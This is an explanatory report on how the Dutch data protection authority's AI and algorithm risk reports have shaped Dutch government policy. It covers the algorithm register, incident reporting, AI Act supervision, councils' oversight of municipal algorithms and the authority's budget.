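The AP warns that a small bias at each step of a selection process can add up to a large one. In another example with invented numbers, two groups of 1,600 equally suitable people go through four rounds of selection. In each round, 50% of the first group pass, compared with 45% of the second. At the end, 100 people remain from the first group and about 66 from the second, so the second group's chances of being selected are about a third lower.

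The effect may not be this regular. If an early filter is too strict with one group, its members who pass may be stronger on average and do better in later rounds. The AP gives no measurements of the combined effect in real procedures, so its size is unknown. The arithmetic is still a good reason to test the whole chain, because each provider could truthfully report a small difference even when the combined difference is large.

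Selection algorithms are difficult to check from outside. A regulator has to see both the candidate's and the employer's side of a system, but many providers sell only by contract, and some only to employers with more than 1,000 staff. To detect discrimination, the regulator would have to run large numbers of similar and different candidate profiles through the software. There is also no overview of which employers use which systems, and for now the AI Act will only require public organisations to register their use.

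### What councillors can see of municipal algorithms

Elected councils are supposed to supervise how their municipalities use selection models, for example in social security. For the third edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens studied whether councils can do this. In March and April 2024 it surveyed municipal organisations, councillors, local audit offices and local ombudspersons. It received answers from 85 municipal organisations, 35 audit offices and 27 councillors, but hardly any from ombudspersons.

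Only 28% of the municipal organisations were certain they had an overview of their algorithms and AI. About as many shared such an overview with the council or other watchdogs, or could do so on request. One organisation asked why the survey had questions about involving citizens and the council, and whether involving them would soon be a legal duty. More than 90% wanted clear frameworks or rules for democratic control.

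Three quarters of the 27 councillors who answered the survey said that their council did not really discuss algorithms and AI, and three quarters thought it could not supervise them properly. More than half said that the subject was not a priority and that councillors did not know enough about AI or how it works. One asked for a list of sample questions to put to the municipality, which would be an easy place to start. The sample is very small, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most councillors. The situation in other councils may therefore be worse, although the survey can't show that.

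The AP turned the study into six conditions for democratic control in a position paper for the Senate, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* of February 2025:

- Administrators and officials understand the algorithms they use.
- There are enough staff for human control of AI systems.
- Outside watchdogs, such as audit offices, have enough money.
- Government bodies are open about their algorithms.
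- Representatives have time and attention for the subject, also outside committees on digital affairs.
- Representatives have access to independent expertise.

The paper does not specify how much staff, money or time would be enough. It is more concrete in calling for compulsory audits of all risky algorithms, including those that fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The audits would give councillors findings to ask about. Local audit offices could hardly carry them out with their present resources. Fewer than one in ten had investigated algorithms and published anything about it in the previous five years, and one reported a budget of €30,000 a year for all its investigations.

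## What does the RAN keep recommending, and has anyone acted on it?

In one edition of the RAN after another, the AP asks the government to make the algorithm register compulsory, organisations to report AI incidents and learn from them, and the cabinet to set up and fund supervision of the AI Act in good time. It also asks for a national approach to AI that gives responsible use as much weight as innovation. The cabinet has agreed with much of this in writing but has been much slower to pass laws or provide money.

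### How the cabinet comes to reply

The cabinet does not have to respond to the RAN. It is up to the relevant parliamentary committee to ask for a response, according to an official note from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Kabinetsreactie op periodiek AP rapport AI/algoritme risico's (RAN4)* (2025).

Two Senate committees discussed the RAN's first edition in November 2023, four months after it came out. On 6 December they sent the government 44 questions and asked for answers within four weeks if possible. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen answered more than four months later, on 11 April 2024. Her answers are in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024).

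Many of these answers list instruments that the government already had or was preparing, but one describes a concrete change. The first edition had repeated the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 finding that the police did not properly check their crime prediction system for bias. Van Huffelen wrote that the police had since made such checks routine, assessed the system's effect on human rights and published it in the algorithm register. She credited the Court of Audit's report with giving the police the means to improve, so the RAN probably played a small part at most.

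The House of Representatives did something similar with the fourth edition, published on 12 February 2025. In April, its digital affairs committee asked for a response. The caretaker cabinet's reply, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), came on 21 August, when the fifth edition was already out.

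| What the AP asked for | The cabinet's reply in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Use of European standards in the government's guide to responsible algorithms | Accepted |
| A broader approach to risk than following one law at a time | Accepted, with work already under way |
| More knowledge of AI | Accepted, with courses for officials already under way |
| Chatbots and AI content that people can recognise as AI | Already under way, through AI Act duties due in August 2026 |
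| Faster registration of algorithms | Already under way for high-risk systems; a legal duty left open |
| More research into chatbots in mental health care | No specific research under way and no promise to start any |

The cabinet did not refuse any request outright, but most of what it accepted was already part of its plans. It made no commitment on compulsory registration or research into therapy chatbots, the two requests that would have required a new decision.

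The cabinet does not appear to have responded similarly to the fifth or sixth edition yet, although it may have addressed their contents in letters on other subjects.

### A compulsory algorithm register

The first edition recommended that government bodies be required to register their high-risk applications, on the grounds that people can hardly object to an algorithm they don't know exists. The House had already asked for a compulsory register in the parliamentary year 2021–2022. The cabinet launched a voluntary one in December 2022.

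The government has missed its own targets for filling the algorithm register. In February 2023 Van Huffelen promised that information on all government algorithms would be public by the end of that year, according to Compact's *Beyond transparency*. In December 2023 the register held just over 235 algorithms. The cabinet then aimed to register at least central government's high-risk and other influential algorithms in 2025. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register. It also found that these organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

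In the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compares the register with a list of 370 algorithms that ministries drew up to prepare for the AI Act. Ministries and their agencies had 199 algorithms in the register on 11 July 2025 and 232 on 21 November. At that pace of 33 in 19 weeks, they would need about another year and a half to reach 370.

The two lists may not match exactly, however, because a ministry can find an algorithm during its inventory and correctly leave it out of the register. Category A of the register is for high-risk AI systems, and category B is for other algorithms with a large influence on people, such as those that affect how the government classifies someone. Government bodies may also publish less important algorithms in category C, but they don't have to.

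The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) reports, for example, that the Netherlands Enterprise Agency had identified 38 algorithms and published nine of them. The consumer and market authority ACM had about 50 algorithms, all in the lower categories, and had published two. Somebody has to find each algorithm, classify it, describe it and check the description before it is registered, so some of the unpublished algorithms may still have been going through that process.

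The register also includes simple algorithms that are not AI under the AI Act, and these may not be among the 370. The number of AI systems missing from the register could therefore be lower or higher than the 138 found by subtraction. The figure from the Court of Audit's own investigation makes it unlikely that differences in definition explain the whole gap.

The total also doesn't show which algorithms the public can look up. The AP found that nearly 20% of the entries that government bodies added or changed between June and December 2025 concerned secure email or anonymizing documents. Only 15% concerned municipal work in social services and care. The register did gain some important systems, including one that the Child Care and Protection Board uses to predict whether young sex offenders will reoffend. Many municipal bodies had still not registered anything.

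The cabinet has given several reasons for not yet making registration compulsory. It wanted a Dutch duty to fit the AI Act, on which the EU had only just reached a political agreement (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). The AI Act has its own registration duty for high-risk systems, so the two sets of rules could overlap. The economic affairs ministry added that registration takes up scarce IT staff who also have to modernise old systems.

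Waiting for the AI Act made sense in 2023, but its final text has been available since 2024. The EU's database also won't help with simple algorithms that fall outside the Act. The cabinet itself told the Senate in April 2024 that such algorithms can threaten fundamental rights.

The cabinet's position on making the register compulsory seems to have softened. In April 2024 it was looking into how to do this, but in August 2025 it was looking into whether it was desirable at all. The AP counted two missed chances in the second half of 2025. The cabinet concluded its study of the register by pointing to its measures other than a legal duty, and a consultation on administrative law ended without concrete steps. In February 2026 the AP asked the new cabinet to put compulsory registration in the coalition agreement.

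An incomplete register is also of little use to the public. In 2024, Van Huffelen cited a survey in which only 9% of the Dutch population knew of the register, which had about 400 to 500 visitors a week. The cabinet did not want to advertise it yet because people might look for the algorithm that affected them and not find it.

### Reporting incidents and learning from them

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has been concerned about incidents since at least the fourth edition, in which it rated progress as insufficient. The rating has not improved since. The AP bases its concern partly on a lack of evidence, because incidents often stay hidden. It also finds that organisations are not preparing well enough for the incident reports that the AI Act will require.

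In its August 2025 letter, the cabinet agrees that AI brings new incidents but gives no plan for collecting reports of them. In 2024 it had pointed to the AI Act, which requires users of high-risk systems to monitor them and report incidents. That addresses the problem for those systems, but only once the duties start, and it does little about a simple algorithm that wrongly selects a family for a check.

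Experts whom the government consulted in late 2022 warned that a special complaints desk for algorithms might leave the country with too many complaints desks. The government added that it is not always clear at once whether a problem involves an algorithm. It therefore asked the DCA to list the existing desks and check whether people could find them.

This is a sensible way to help someone with a complaint, but it won't produce a national picture of incidents unless the desks also recognise the algorithm behind a complaint and share what they learn. The DCA planned to work on this with the desks in 2024, but the AP's later ratings suggest it did not make enough difference.

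### Supervisors, standards and a postponed law

The first edition also called for stronger internal and external supervision of organisations. The cabinet responded with money for the DCA, whose budget was to rise from €1 million in 2023 to €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. It saw no need to widen the AP's powers. In its view, the GDPR already gave the AP enough tools to supervise algorithms that use personal data, and more than twenty Dutch supervisors had powers in fields where organisations use algorithms and AI.

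The AI Act requires each EU country to appoint supervisors to enforce it. Three Dutch ministries asked the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, for advice. In late 2024 the AP and RDI recommended supervision by sector with central coordination. A supervisor that already knows a field such as banking would also look at the AI in it, while the coordinators would keep the approach consistent.

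The implementation act, which the cabinet was still preparing in August 2025, has to turn such a division into law. A draft was open for public consultation from 20 April to 1 June 2026, according to *The EU AI Act in the Netherlands* (2026) by the compliance company Glacis. The paper describes a Dutch model in which ten authorities share the work and the AP and RDI coordinate. The AP takes the lead on banned uses, transparency and most high-risk systems.

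That is close to what the two supervisors had advised. It is probably the clearest case of the AP's advice becoming a policy proposal, but the advice came from a separate document that ministries had requested, not from the RAN.

In the sixth edition, the AP writes that without the act and enough money, supervisors cannot properly enforce or explain the rules, and the regulatory sandbox cannot start. The sandbox was due by August 2026, according to PPC Land's account of the fifth edition. That date was hard to meet because the draft act was still in consultation in the spring.

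The standards for the AI Act were also late. The AP expected about ten, but by early 2026 only one, on setting up a quality management system, was far enough along for a consultation that autumn. The Dutch cabinet can't solve this alone, since the standards are European.

The European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone parts of the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital rules. The AP objected that a pause would prolong uncertainty and take away the urgency for companies and users to control their risks. It also thought the uncertainty could slow innovation, the opposite of what the Commission wanted.

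There is some tension in the AP's position, because it rated progress on standards as insufficient but did not want to give companies more time to wait for them. Instead, it wanted to speed up the preparations, with supervisors giving guidance on basics such as how to classify a system. This guidance could help a company get started, but it can't fully replace a technical standard. However, a later deadline makes it easier for organisations to put off their preparations, which was the AP's worry.

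The AP seems to have lost this argument. High-risk duties in areas such as recruitment were originally due on 2 August 2026, and the proposal was to move them to 2 December 2027, according to Agent Liability's *Netherlands AI regulation AP operators guide 2026* (2026). The compulsory test that Monterie reported on is now due in December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned and about half a year later than the "mid-2027" that the AP had mentioned in the sixth edition.

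On 29 April 2026, before the outcome was known, Dutch members of parliament discussed the roles and capacity of the AP and the ACM with national supervisors (Staten-Generaal, 2026). They also spoke to civil rights organisations that day. The AP therefore had a more direct way to reach parliament than its twice-yearly report.

### A national approach and knowledge of AI

The AP's calls for a national approach have changed over the years. In the third edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), it suggested national investment in support for local and national organisations, for instance through an AI coordination centre, because its municipal study had found weak local oversight. In the fourth edition, it made a first attempt at a multi-year action plan for improving AI literacy within organisations, meaning knowing enough about AI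 to use it responsibly and notice when something is wrong.

The cabinet published a national digital strategy on 4 July 2025, with AI as one of its main subjects, but it was not quite the plan the AP had in mind. In the sixth edition, the AP criticises the strategy for promoting the use of AI at the risk of neglecting responsible use. The AP also says the strategy gives too little attention to people who struggle to keep up. Research by the University of Twente found that older people and those with less education or a lower income benefit less from digitalisation.

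On AI literacy, the cabinet thanked the AP for its action plan and pointed to a training programme and a basic course on generative AI for civil servants. It did not report how many had taken the course or what they could do afterwards. The sixth edition cites a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights which suggests that more is needed. The agency found that many people working in sectors with high-risk AI did not know how to assess its risks systematically. None of those it interviewed about education mentioned the right to education as something AI could affect.

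The sixth edition also mentions a proposed AI competence centre, which could organise this knowledge. It resembles the coordination centre from the third edition, but the cabinet may not have got the idea from the AP. The AI Act is another likely cause of the courses, since its duty to make sure staff know enough about AI took effect in February 2025.

### When the government cites the AP

The government cites the RAN. Its December 2023 letter repeats the first edition's recommendation on registration, and its August 2025 letter calls the reports a good gauge that helps the cabinet sharpen its policy where necessary. These references show that officials read the RAN, but they are weaker evidence that it changed a decision, especially on registration, which the House had already demanded and which is still not required by law.

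Some of the AP's more specific influence comes from work outside the RAN, where it gave officials usable answers to concrete questions. The economic affairs ministry uses the AP's definition of risk selection to decide which algorithms to register. The cabinet's first position on generative AI, from December 2023, was partly based on separate AP advice. In 2026, according to Tweede Kamer records, the cabinet referred to an AP warning when answering parliamentary questions about autonomous AI assistants.

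It is unclear whether EU bodies, the OECD or foreign supervisors use the RAN. The DCA is responsible for bringing Dutch findings to international discussions, and the English editions make that easier. Most of the visible borrowing is by the AP, which uses the OECD's incident trends and the EU agency's research on fundamental rights.

### Asking for money for itself

The AP recommends more money and powers for AI supervision, some of which would go to the AP itself. It also gives the poor ratings that support this recommendation. Readers therefore have more reason to be cautious about it than about the recommendation on registration, which would mainly create work for other government bodies.

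The AP replies that supervision is a condition for responsible innovation, and considers it unwise to invest in an AI factory but not in the system that has to keep AI safe. Its complaint rests partly on verifiable facts. The implementation act was late, and the AP says its funding for AI Act supervision from 2026 onward had still not been arranged in February 2026.

The cabinet is nevertheless cutting the AP's total budget. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that it will be €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and €49.4 million in 2030. The cut for 2027 is €3.8 million smaller than the government had planned a year earlier. The AP says it needs €100 million. These amounts cover all its work, including privacy complaints and data breaches, so they don't show how much AI supervision alone should cost.

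The government sent parliament a report on a broad evaluation of the AP in March 2025, according to a list of documents from the Eerste Kamer. That was too early to settle the AP's request, because in August 2025 the supervisors still had to work out what their new tasks under the AI Act would cost, based on the implementation act that the cabinet was preparing. An independent check of those calculations would test the request better than the AP's own ratings or its current budget.
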